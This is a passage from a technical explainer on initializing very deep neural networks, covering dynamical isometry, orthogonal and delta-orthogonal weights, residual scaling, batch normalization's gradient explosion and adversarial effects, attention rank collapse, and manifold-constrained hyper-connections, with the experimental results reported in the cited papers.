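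A random orthogonal matrix can be sampled by factoring an $N \times N$ matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian numbers as $A = QR$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $R$ is upper triangular, and then multiplying each column of $Q$ by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of $R$. This sign correction makes the factorization unique, so rotating $A$ rotates the corrected $Q$ in the same way. A Gaussian matrix has the same distribution after any rotation, so the corrected $Q$ does too, which makes it uniformly distributed over the orthogonal matrices. Without the correction, $Q$ would still be orthogonal, but its distribution would depend on the software's sign convention. Multiplying the corrected $Q$ by $\sigma_w$ gives the layer's weights.

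If a layer has more outputs than inputs, the same procedure on a tall $A$ gives orthonormal columns, and the layer still preserves the length of every input vector. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs uses the transpose of such a matrix and must discard some input directions.

For tanh, expanding the formulas of the previous section around $q^* = 0$ gives the remaining settings:

$$\sigma_w^2 \approx 1 + 2q^*, \qquad \sigma_b^2 \approx \tfrac43 q^{*3}, \qquad \text{variance of the squared singular values} \approx 8Lq^{*2}.$$

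Setting $q^* = 1/\sqrt{8L}$ keeps the variance near one. At 200 layers this is 0.025, which makes $\sigma_w^2$ about 1.05 and $\sigma_b^2$ about 0.00002. Pennington and colleagues used almost exactly these values for the most isometric of their 200-layer networks. The inputs should start at the same scale, with a mean squared component of about 0.024. Inputs standardized to variance one reach this scale when multiplied by 0.15.

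Pennington and colleagues found that learning speed and test accuracy both peaked at a small nonzero $q^*$, rather than as $q^*$ approached zero. A network with $q^*$ very close to zero is nearly linear, and it has to leave that regime to learn anything that a single matrix could not represent.

### Why end-to-end strength matters

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe and colleagues studied networks with no activation function. Such a network can only compute a matrix product, but its training is still nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the weights of all the others.

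Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The correlations between inputs and targets then form a matrix, and each of its singular values $s$ defines a mode, a pair of directions that the network must learn to connect with strength $s$. Suppose also that the initial weights are aligned, so that each layer passes a mode on to the next without mixing it with the others. Each mode then evolves independently. If its strength in layer $i$ is $a_i$, its end-to-end strength is the product $u = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_L$, and it contributes $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$ to the loss. Gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes $a_i$ at the rate $\eta(s-u)u/a_i$. When all layers start with equal strengths, adding up their contributions gives

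$$\frac{du}{dt} = \eta L\, u^{2-2/L}(s-u).$$

The factor $L$ appears because each step updates all $L$ layers. The largest stable learning rate falls as $1/L$, which cancels this factor, so the number of training steps stays bounded as the network gets deeper.

The factor $u^{2-2/L}$, which is close to $u^2$ in a deep network, makes a mode with a small end-to-end strength $u$ learn very slowly at first. This plateau lasts for a time proportional to $1/u$, where $u$ is the starting strength. With $s = 1$ and many layers, a mode that starts at 0.001 takes about 180 times as many steps to reach 0.99 as one that starts at 0.5. Most singular values of a product of many Gaussian weight matrices are close to zero, so most directions start on the plateau. Orthogonal weights avoid it because every direction starts at strength one.

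Random orthogonal weights satisfy only part of the assumptions, since nothing aligns them with the task. For this case Saxe and colleagues relied on experiments. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers and 1,000 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, and counted the steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold. They tried twenty learning rates at each depth and kept the fastest. With orthogonal weights the number of steps did not grow with depth. With independent random weights scaled to preserve length on average, it did. (The text describes these weights as Gaussian and a figure caption describes them as uniform.)

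The experiment also included greedy pretraining, a common way to prepare deep networks at the time, in which each layer first learns to reproduce its own input without labels. The pretrained networks had learning times indistinguishable from those of networks initialized with orthogonal weights. Saxe and colleagues argue that pretraining works in linear networks because it leaves the end-to-end strengths near one.

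### A proof for linear networks

Hu, Xiao and Pennington removed the alignment assumption in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020). They proved that gradient descent from orthogonal weights converges to the best solution if the network is wide enough, and that the required width depends on the data and the number of outputs but not on the depth. With the best learning rate, the loss falls by a constant factor at each step, at the same rate as in ordinary one-layer linear regression.

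In the proof, every product of consecutive layers starts as an isometry up to scale. Each layer needs to move only a distance proportional to $1/L$ to fit the data, so the changes to all $L$ layers together shift the singular values of these products by at most 10 percent. Gradients therefore continue to pass through the network easily during training.

Gaussian weights fail if the network is much deeper than it is wide. A Gaussian layer with $N$ neurons preserves a vector's squared length on average, but it shrinks the average length by a fraction of at least $0.1/N$. This shrinkage compounds over the layers, and only rare, very large outcomes keep the average squared length constant. Hu and colleagues proved that if the width grows more slowly than $L^{1-\gamma}$, where $L$ is the depth and $\gamma$ is some positive constant, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays almost flat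 for a number of steps exponential in $L^\gamma$. Raising the learning rate does not help unless it is exponentially large.

They also trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on synthetic data. With orthogonal initialization, the width needed for training was about the same at every depth, while with Gaussian initialization it grew linearly with depth.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

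Pennington and colleagues tested whether the same advantage appears with nonlinear activation functions. They trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 random initializations. All the networks were critical, so only the spread of their singular values differed. The formulas of the previous section give these variances for the squared singular values:

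| Network | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2 = 1.05$ | 0.9 | 201 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ | 97 | 297 |
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ | 200 | 400 |

The orthogonal tanh network with small weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than the least isometric ReLU network. Orthogonal weights clearly outperformed Gaussian ones only in the first row, the only case where they bring the variance down to about one. The ranking was the same for plain gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each with its own best learning rate. In the first row, the choice of weights mattered much more than the choice of optimizer.

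Pennington and colleagues measured how training time depends on depth by counting the steps that orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25 percent accuracy. The best learning rate fell as $1/L$ and the training time grew as $\sqrt L$, so nonlinear networks lose some of the depth-independence of linear ones. The threshold is low, since guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent, and it measures only early learning. The ReLU networks were also at a disadvantage because they lacked the skip connections and normalization that designers normally add at such depths.

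### Why the learning rate falls with depth

Hayase and Karakida explained the $1/L$ rule with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's output distribution is to each combination of weights. For squared error, it equals the curvature of the loss at a perfect fit. They considered one training example at a time. The nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix, divided by the width, are then those of

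$$H = \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_{l-1}\, J_l J_l^T,$$

where $J_l$ is the Jacobian from the inputs of layer $l$'s neurons to the network's output, and $q_{l-1}$ here is the mean squared output of the layer before.

In an isometric network each $J_l J_l^T$ is close to the identity, so $H$ is close to $qL$ times the identity. The curvature is then nearly the same in every direction that affects the output, and a single learning rate suits all of them. With a wide spread of singular values, the steepest directions would limit the learning rate, and training would be slow along the flattest. Even in an isometric network, the curvature $qL$ grows with depth because each layer adds a term. If the loss is averaged over the outputs, the learning rate must stay below about $2/(qL)$, which is 0.01 for 200 layers with $q = 1$.

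Hayase and Karakida checked this limit by training hard-tanh networks of many depths, one example at a time, on 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 500 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Accuracy collapsed close to the predicted limit. At large depths, a few networks trained successfully at slightly higher learning rates, but by then their spectra had changed greatly from the initial ones. The theory does not cover large batches, in which correlations between examples can raise the largest eigenvalue.

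### Delta-orthogonal kernels for convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Each position holds a vector of $c$ numbers, one per channel. A $k \times k$ kernel contains $k^2$ matrices, one for each neighboring position. To compute the output at a position, the layer multiplies each neighbor's vector by the corresponding matrix and adds the results. Filling the matrices with independent random numbers gives the layer the same Marchenko–Pastur spread as a fully connected Gaussian layer, so it cannot be an isometry.

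Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, solved this with delta-orthogonal kernels, which take three steps to build:

1. Draw a random $c_{in} \times c_{out}$ matrix with orthonormal rows, where the number of output channels is at least the number of input channels.
2. Set all $k^2$ matrices of the kernel to zero.
3. Put the random matrix, multiplied by $\sigma_w$, at the center of the kernel.

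At initialization the layer rotates the channel vector at each position without mixing positions, so it changes the length of the whole signal only by the factor $\sigma_w$. The weights that start at zero generally have nonzero gradients, so the network can learn to combine neighboring pixels. The critical values of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ are the same as for fully connected layers.

Xiao and colleagues also built orthogonal kernels that spread their weight over all $k^2$ positions. To make each one, they start from a $1 \times 1$ identity kernel and enlarge it $k-1$ times by convolving it with a $2 \times 2$ block made from random projection matrices. These kernels also preserve length, and networks of up to thousands of layers that used them reached 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. But test accuracy fell with depth, until the deepest network was barely better than a fully connected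 one.

The likely reason is that each layer blurs spatial structure. For a one-dimensional signal with eight positions and a kernel whose variance is spread evenly over three positions, the theory of Xiao and colleagues predicts that a critical layer preserves the spatially uniform part of the signal's covariance but multiplies even the slowest-fading nonuniform pattern by 0.80. After 50 layers, only about 0.00002 of that pattern is left. With delta-orthogonal kernels, the factor is one for every pattern, so none of them fade. An isometric Jacobian is therefore not enough for a convolutional network to generalize, because the signal can keep its length while losing its spatial arrangement.

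Xiao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers with delta-orthogonal kernels and tanh, without lowering the learning rate during training. The 10,000-layer networks reached 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data did not depend on depth. A 2,048-layer network with the spread-out orthogonal kernels reached only about 70 percent on CIFAR-10.

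In a direct comparison on MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with orthogonal kernels reached 95 percent accuracy after 10,000 steps, while one with critical Gaussian kernels was still below 60 percent after 90,000. This is the clearest evidence that criticality alone is not enough in very deep networks.

However, test accuracy stopped improving with depth somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. The paper's best CIFAR-10 accuracy, 89.9 percent, came from a network with only 50 layers that kept the images at full resolution, whereas the very deep networks shrank them early to save computation.

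### Workarounds for ReLU

ReLU networks have a problem besides the spread of their singular values: they make different inputs look alike. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, derived how the similarity between two inputs changes from layer to layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two perpendicular inputs have overlapping representations after one layer. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between two signals, a wide critical layer changes it on average to

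$$\rho' = \rho\Big(\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}\Big) + \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\pi}.$$

If two inputs have a cosine similarity of zero, the similarity of their representations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and about 0.99 after 50. The later layers then have very little information to tell the inputs apart.

Burkholz and Dubatovka avoid both problems by mirroring the weights. They draw a matrix $W_0$ of half the usual width and height and set

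$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_0 & -W_0 \\ -W_0 & W_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The neurons then come in pairs that receive $h$ and $-h$. After the ReLU, one neuron of each pair holds the positive part of $h$ and the other holds the negative part. The next layer subtracts one from the other and recovers $h$ exactly. The network is therefore linear at initialization, and if $W_0$ is orthogonal with $\sigma_w = 1$, it has perfect isometry at any depth. Training adjusts all four blocks separately, so the network can become nonlinear. However, $N$ neurons carry only $N/2$ independent signals at the start.

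They compared this scheme with the usual ReLU initialization, critical Gaussian weights, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks lost accuracy as they got deeper, while mirrored networks stayed stable, though the deepest networks tested had only ten hidden layers. Orthogonal $W_0$ was the most reliable, but Gaussian $W_0$, which keeps inputs distinguishable without being isometric, also consistently beat the usual scheme. At these depths, much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping inputs distinguishable.

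Another option is the shifted ReLU from the 2018 paper by Pennington and colleagues. With a $q^*$ of 0.026, 99.9 percent of the neurons are on the part of the function with slope one. One can also stretch the activation function instead of shrinking the signals. Doubling the linear range of hard-tanh has the same effect on the slopes as dividing $q^*$ by four, and Hayase and Karakida used a stretched hard-tanh to keep their inputs at variance one. *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) also links effective initialization to the linearity of the activation function.

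All of these methods make the network nearly linear at initialization. They differ in how the network departs from linearity, which may affect what it learns.

### Where orthogonal weights help little

Pennington and colleagues acknowledged that switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights had given mixed results in earlier work on nonlinear networks. One possible reason is that, according to their theory, the switch helps only slightly in ReLU networks and in tanh networks with large weights.

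The advantage of orthogonal over Gaussian weights also depends on depth. In the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, it was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications in 2013. Gaussian weights spread the singular values much less at that depth than at 100 layers.

The advantage can also disappear when networks are very wide. Hu and colleagues note that Gaussian linear networks also train efficiently once they are wide enough relative to their depth, as Du and Hu proved in 2019. A similar argument applies to nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width and a small learning rate, where training follows the neural tangent kernel, a fixed matrix that describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. If the network has only a few outputs, the entries of this matrix are averages over many neurons, and Gaussian and orthogonal weights give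 the same averages, so both kinds of network should learn at the same speed. Hayase and Karakida mention a study of this regime by Huang, Du and Xu, which covers orthogonal weights but not networks with dynamical isometry.

Real classifiers have finite width and often use large learning rates. The experiments with 200 and 4,000 layers show that orthogonal weights can still matter a great deal for such networks, at least when they are deep relative to their width.

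Designers rarely train very deep plain networks. Most deep networks today, including the transformers behind language models, have skip connections and normalization layers. Xiao and colleagues expected these features to remain important because the accuracy of their plain networks had leveled off long before 10,000 layers. But orthogonal initialization is easy to try, and TensorFlow has included both of their convolutional kernels.

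### Recognizing a bad initialization

The most obvious symptom is a loss that stays flat from the first step. In a narrow, deep Gaussian network, both the output and the gradients are close to zero, so the loss stays near the value it would have if the network always output zero. For a ten-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, that value is $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Training for longer is unlikely to help, given the exponential training times in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

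A flat loss can also come from the collapsed representations of the ordered phase. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST with many weight variances. The maximum trainable depth was about six times the distance over which differences between signals fade. In the ordered phase, that distance is $-1/\ln\chi$ layers. If $\chi$ is 0.95, it is about 20 layers, so training should start to fail at a depth of around 120.

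One can check for collapse by sending two unrelated inputs through the untrained network and computing the cosine between their representations at each layer. If the cosine climbs toward one, the later layers cannot separate the inputs. Comparing an input with a slightly altered copy can reveal the chaotic phase, in which the two representations drift apart. A network in this phase may still fit its training data, but what it learns about one image will not carry over to a similar one.

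A very small usable learning rate is harder to interpret, because even an isometric network needs a rate proportional to $1/L$. Doubling the number of layers in such a network should therefore halve the largest stable rate. If the rate falls much faster than that as layers are added, exploding gradients are a likely cause, and the designer can check whether $\chi$ is above one.

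## Skip connections, normalization and attention

Most deep networks today train well without the careful initialization that plain networks need. They add the input of each block of layers to its output, rescale the signals inside the network, or both. Either change alters the Jacobian, so we can no longer use the theory for plain networks to determine whether such a network is isometric.

### Residual blocks

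A skip connection carries the input of a block past its layers and adds it to their output:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + F_l(x_{l-1}).$$

The function $F_l$ is the residual branch, and a network made of such blocks is a residual network. If $A_l$ is the Jacobian of the branch, the Jacobian of the block is $I + A_l$, and the whole network has

$$J = (I+A_L)\cdots(I+A_2)(I+A_1).$$

Small branches keep every factor close to the identity. How small the branches must be depends on how their effects add up over $L$ blocks.

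Suppose each branch has independent random weights and multiplies the squared length of a typical vector by $s^2$. For a vector $v$ of length one,

$$\|(I+A)v\|^2 = 1 + 2v^TAv + \|Av\|^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because $Av$ is as likely to point along $v$ as against it. One block therefore multiplies the mean squared length by $1+s^2$, and the mean squared singular value of $J$ is $(1+s^2)^L$. Critical ReLU weights have $s^2 = 1$, so in a residual network with 100 blocks this mean is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Dividing each branch by $\sqrt L$ makes $s^2 = c/L$ for some constant $c$, and $(1+c/L)^L$ never exceeds $e^c$, however deep the network is.

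The spread also stays bounded. A block's squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $I + A + A^T + AA^T$. When $s$ is small, almost all of their variance comes from $A + A^T$, which contributes $2s^2$. The addition rule for free matrices then gives a relative variance of $2Ls^2 = 2c$ for $L$ blocks, compared with at least $L$ in a plain network with Gaussian weights.

Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, derived the full spectrum for wide, deep residual networks whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/(NL)$:

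$$S_{JJ^T}(y) = e^{-c(1+2y)}.$$

Here $c$ is $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared slope of the activation function, averaged over the layers. For ReLU it is $\sigma_w^2/2$. The activation function affects the spectrum only through $c$, and Gaussian and orthogonal weights give the same result. The two main requirements for plain networks, orthogonal weights and a nearly linear activation function, no longer apply because the identity carries most of the signal.

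The largest squared singular value is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \big(1+c+\sqrt{c(2+c)}\big)\,e^{\sqrt{c(2+c)}},$$

and the smallest is $1/\lambda_{\max}$. With $c = 0.01$ the singular values lie between 0.87 and 1.15, with $c = 0.125$ between 0.60 and 1.66, and with $c = 1$ between 0.22 and 4.6. The scaling by $1/\sqrt L$ thus keeps the spectrum bounded, but isometry also requires a small $c$. Even then some directions are stretched slightly, so a residual layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most one needs further constraints.

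Tarnowski and colleagues tested the formula on fully connected residual networks with 10 and 20 blocks, using images from CIFAR-10. They chose the weights so that $c$ was 0.125 for ReLU, tanh, hard-tanh, sigmoid and several other activation functions, and the measured spectra matched the formula's predictions. Most of the networks learned at similar speeds with the same $c$, and their learning curves differed more with the same weight variance. Sigmoid networks learned much more slowly despite having the same initial spectrum, because their signals grew from block to block and saturated the neurons.

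The $1/\sqrt L$ rule relies on the branches being independent. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) gives a bound that holds for any weights. If no branch stretches a vector by more than $K$ before scaling, and each is divided by $L$, every singular value of $J$ lies between $(1-K/L)^L$ and $(1+K/L)^L$. These limits approach $e^{-K}$ and $e^K$ as $L$ grows. Dividing by $\sqrt L$ gives no such guarantee. With 100 blocks and $K = 1$, branches that all stretch the same direction could amplify it by $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. Training may align the branches because it adjusts them all to reduce the same loss. Good conditioning at initialization therefore does not bound the singular values after training.

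Without any scaling, how fast gradients grow in a residual network depends on the activation function. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that squared gradients in tanh residual networks grow like $e^{a\sqrt L}$ for some constant $a$, more slowly than the exponential growth possible in plain networks. The sum carried by the skip connections grows with each block and pushes more neurons into the flat parts of tanh. The mean squared slope at block $l$ therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt l$, and adding these terms over $L$ blocks gives the $\sqrt L$ in the exponent. ReLU never saturates, so in their full residual networks, which have a second weight matrix in each branch, the gradient with respect to the activations grows exponentially. The weight gradients still have about the same size in every layer, because the early layers combine large backward signals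 with small forward ones.

### Branches that start at zero

A simpler way to make $c$ small is to have each branch output zero at initialization. ReZero multiplies each branch by a trainable number $\alpha_l$ that starts at zero, and Fixup initializes the last weight matrix in each branch to zero. Every block therefore starts as the identity, and Tarnowski and colleagues point out that Fixup's initialization is an ideal isometry.

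The network can still learn. In ReZero, the gradient for $\alpha_l$ is the inner product of $F_l(x_{l-1})$ with the backpropagated gradient and is generally nonzero. The weights inside the branch have zero gradient on the first step because their gradient is multiplied by $\alpha_l$, which starts at zero. They start to change once $\alpha_l$ has been updated. In Fixup, the last matrix of each branch changes first.

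The isometry covers only the blocks that keep the same width, so layers that change the width, including the final classifier, need separate treatment. The isometry also describes the network before training, when these blocks pass their input through unchanged. After training, the singular values depend on how the branches grow.

### Why batch normalization can make gradients explode

Batch normalization works on a mini-batch, the group of examples used in one training step. For each neuron, it subtracts the mean input over the mini-batch and divides by the standard deviation. Two trainable parameters then rescale and shift the result. This keeps the forward signal at a fixed size, which would seem to make vanishing and exploding gradients less likely.

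Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, found the opposite for plain networks at initialization. The ReLU case with a large batch shows why. If the input to a ReLU is a standard Gaussian number, the output has a mean square of $1/2$ and a variance of $\tfrac12(1-1/\pi)$, or about 0.341. The next normalization subtracts the mean and enlarges the remaining variation to variance one. Meanwhile the mean squared slope of the ReLU is $1/2$. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

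$$\frac{1/2}{\tfrac12(1-1/\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi-1} \approx 1.467.$$

After 50 layers the gradient is about 14,000 times as long. Smaller weights do not correct this, because the normalization divides out their scale.

For a Gaussian input, the variance of a function's output equals its mean squared slope if the function is linear and is smaller otherwise, so the growth factor is above one for every nonlinear activation function. Yang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for finite batches, assuming that the examples in a batch settle into a symmetric arrangement, as they did in simulations with common activation functions. With a batch of $B$ examples, even a linear network has a factor of $(B-2)/(B-3)$, though this is close to one for large $B$. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization, had suggested that it might bring the singular values of each layer close to one,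 but at initialization it pushes them away from one.

The forward pass is also chaotic. Batch normalization makes each example's representation depend on the rest of its batch, and Yang and colleagues showed that two nearly identical batches drift apart as they pass through the layers. They also found that one training step can greatly reduce the differences in gradient size between layers, provided the initial gradients are not large enough to cause numerical errors. This helps explain why batch normalization works in networks of moderate depth.

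The theorem assumes Gaussian weights and an activation function that stays the same as the network gets deeper, so networks that don't meet these conditions may avoid gradient explosion. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) constructs a batch-normalized network with linear activations whose gradients don't explode.

Skip connections are the usual remedy. Each normalized branch adds variance to the signal on the skip path, so the normalization in block $l$ divides by a standard deviation that grows roughly as $\sqrt l$. The squared gain of the branch therefore falls as $k/l$, where $k$ is the plain network's growth factor, and the product of the terms $1+k/l$ over $L$ blocks grows only as $L^k$. By this estimate, gradients in a ReLU network with 100 blocks grow by a factor in the tens, compared with about 200 million in a plain network. Scaling the weights by $1/\sqrt L$ makes no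 difference if a normalization layer follows them, so the scaling has to come after the normalization.

### What batch normalization does to robustness

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared networks with and without batch normalization, including VGG, a plain convolutional design, and WideResNet, a residual one. They attacked most of the networks with 20 steps of PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 0.01 for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The pixel values were standardized, so 0.03 on CIFAR-10 is less than two of 255 brightness levels. On MNIST they used 100 steps of a similar attack with a limit of 0.1.

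| Data and network | Batch normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | Random noise (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | no | 98.0 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| | yes | 97.9 | 76.6 | 22.9 |
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | no | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 |
| | yes | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | no | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 |
| | yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer WideResNet | Fixup, one layer left | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 |
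| | yes | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG (top five guesses) | no | 90.4 | 60.7 | 32.8 |
| | yes | 91.5 | 65.4 | 22.0 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy slightly in most cases and lowered adversarial accuracy in all of them. Its effect on accuracy under random noise was less consistent, with some ImageNet networks improving. A higher learning rate and longer training did not close the gap on CIFAR-10.

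An attack can fail on a network that is not robust if its gradients are hidden. Galloway and colleagues checked for this on ImageNet by making adversarial images on one network and testing them on another. Images made on networks without batch normalization did more damage to normalized networks than the reverse, so hidden gradients do not explain the difference in robustness. They did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation, and stronger attacks would probably lower all the accuracy figures under attack.

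It is less certain why batch normalization reduces adversarial robustness. Galloway and colleagues call their results consistent with the exploding gradients of the mean-field theory, but a single normalized layer was enough to cut the MNIST network's adversarial accuracy by 44 points, which gradient growth over many layers cannot explain. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead attributes the vulnerability to the way batch normalization works after training, when it replaces the batch statistics with averages collected from the training data. An attack shifts the distribution of the inputs, so the stored averages no longer fit. A related possibility is that dividing by the stored standard deviation amplifies neurons whose inputs varied little in the training data, since an attacker can change those inputs by more than they varied there.

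These experiments show that a technique can make a network easier to train and also easier to fool. Good initial conditioning also did not guarantee robustness. The Fixup WideResNet, whose blocks start as exact identities, kept 20.3 percent accuracy under attack, while the plain 8-layer VGG kept 52.9 percent. The two networks also differ in depth and width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skip connections, which Galloway and colleagues left to future work.

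### Attention and rank collapse

Transformers represent a text as a list of tokens with one vector each. An attention layer lets the tokens exchange information by replacing each vector with a weighted average:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} V x_j.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one for each token $i$, and $V$ is a trainable matrix.

Averaging makes the tokens more alike. Suppose there are $n$ tokens and every weight is at least $\delta$. Putting weight $\delta$ on every token contributes the same amount to each average, so only the remaining weight, $1-n\delta$, can preserve differences. In each coordinate, the gap between the highest and lowest values after averaging is at most $1-n\delta$ times the gap before. The matrix $V$ acts on every token alike and does not generally reverse this. After many such layers, all tokens have nearly the same vector, and the matrix of token vectors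 is close to a rank-one matrix. This is called rank collapse, and Dong and colleagues (2021) and Noci and colleagues (2022) studied it in attention networks.

Rank collapse also stops the attention weights from learning. If all the vectors $x_j$ are equal, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the weights has no effect on the output and their gradient is zero.

Skip connections counteract the collapse by passing each token's own vector along. How well this works again depends on the size of the branch. In the worst case, attention is uniform and the branch returns the same vector for every token. If $m$ is the mean of the token vectors and $\alpha$ scales the branch, a block changes $m$ to $m + \alpha Vm$ and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. With a random $V$ that preserves length on average, the squared length of $m$ grows by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ per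 block. If $\alpha = 1$, it grows about a millionfold in 20 blocks, and the differences become negligible in comparison. If $\alpha = 1/\sqrt L$, it grows by less than a factor of $e$ at any depth. The scaling that bounds the residual spectrum therefore also prevents rank collapse in this model.

Many transformers also normalize the input of each branch. This limits how much any branch can add, so the squared length of $m$ grows roughly in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Unlike batch normalization, their normalization layers usually rescale each token's vector by its own size, so they do not make one example depend on others. Attention also preserves differences when each position attends to a different single token, because it then only reorders the tokens.

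### Several parallel residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single skip path of a transformer with $n$ parallel streams, usually four. The streams form the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and each block computes

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + u_l\,F_l(v_l^T X_l).$$

The vector $v_l$ combines the streams into one input for the branch, $u_l$ distributes the branch's output among the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. The skip path through the network is the product of all the matrices $H_l$, rather than the identity as in an ordinary residual network.

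If training can choose $H_l$ freely, this product can explode. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured gains of up to about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek, and the loss jumped during training. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), makes $H_l$ doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to one. Such a matrix cannot increase the length of any vector. The network computes it by making the entries positive and alternately rescaling rows and columns 20 times. Because 20 rounds give only an approximation, the largest gain was about 1.6 instead of one.

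The 27-billion-parameter mHC model scored 51.0 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 for a single stream. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the scores were 63.4, 63.0 and 59.0, in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's later models use mHC.

Doubly stochastic mixing prevents explosion but allows shrinkage. Suppose each of two streams keeps 90 percent of its own content and takes 10 percent from the other. The mixing matrix then has singular values 1, for the mean of the streams, and 0.8, for their difference. After 50 blocks the mean is unchanged, but the difference has shrunk to about 0.00001 of its original size. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved that each mixer multiplies the size of the differences by at most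 $1-n\delta$, where $\delta$ is its smallest entry. The same bound holds for attention. Among nonnegative mixers, only permutations, which reorder the streams, preserve all differences.

Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *JPmHC*, proposed orthogonal mixers to prevent both explosion and shrinkage. They build each one from a matrix $\Omega$ with $\Omega^T = -\Omega$ by the Cayley transform:

$$H = \big(I-\tfrac12\Omega\big)^{-1}\big(I+\tfrac12\Omega\big).$$

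The result is a rotation, so every singular value of the skip path is one at any depth. In practice, a two-step approximation replaces the matrix inverse, which makes the mixers only nearly orthogonal.

The branches still affect the full Jacobian. If they act evenly on all streams, the mean squared singular value is the product of the terms $1+s_l^2$, as in an ordinary residual network, and the branches need a scale of about $1/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of mixers. A network that reuses the same blocks needs a scale of about $1/S$, because the blocks' effects are no longer independent. For doubly stochastic mixers, the usual method of multiplying the layers' S-transforms fails because it doesn't account for which streams the successive mixers shrink. Sengupta and colleagues developed a version of free probability that tracks the streams, and its predictions matched simulations for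 all 12 combinations of mixer and depth they tested.

Their evidence for better performance is weaker. They tested a recursive model with 7 million parameters on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Orthogonal mixing scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher than doubly stochastic mixing on the three reported measures. However, they trained each version only once and reported the best checkpoint for each measure, and the two versions used different rules for reading from and writing to the streams. In a small language model with matching rules, orthogonal mixing gave no improvement, with a loss of 3.24 compared with 3.23 for doubly stochastic mixing.

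Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *oHC*, ran a more controlled comparison on language models with 3.9 billion parameters, 0.4 billion of them active for each token. They trained every version on 73 billion tokens and changed only the mixing. The benchmark score is the average bits per byte over 16 tests, and lower is better.

| Mixing | Training loss | Benchmark score | Mean cosine between streams |
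|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | 1.841 | 1.092 | – |
| Doubly stochastic | 1.820 | 1.080 | 0.81 |
| Identity (no mixing) | 1.819 | 1.072 | 0.66 |
| Rotation | 1.803 | 1.053 | 0.18 |

The rotation beat doubly stochastic mixing by about four times the standard deviation between random seeds, although Guo and colleagues estimated that deviation from only two runs. Preserving singular values cannot fully explain the gain, because the identity also preserves them but scored worse. Guo and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the rotation turning part of what the streams share into differences between them. When they blocked this conversion in a trained model, the streams became as similar as with identity mixing.

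Guo and colleagues found that combining trainable reading and writing with identity mixing works at least as well as mHC. Xie and colleagues had credited the mixing matrix with most of the benefit of hyper-connections, but their test of the separate parts did not include this combination.

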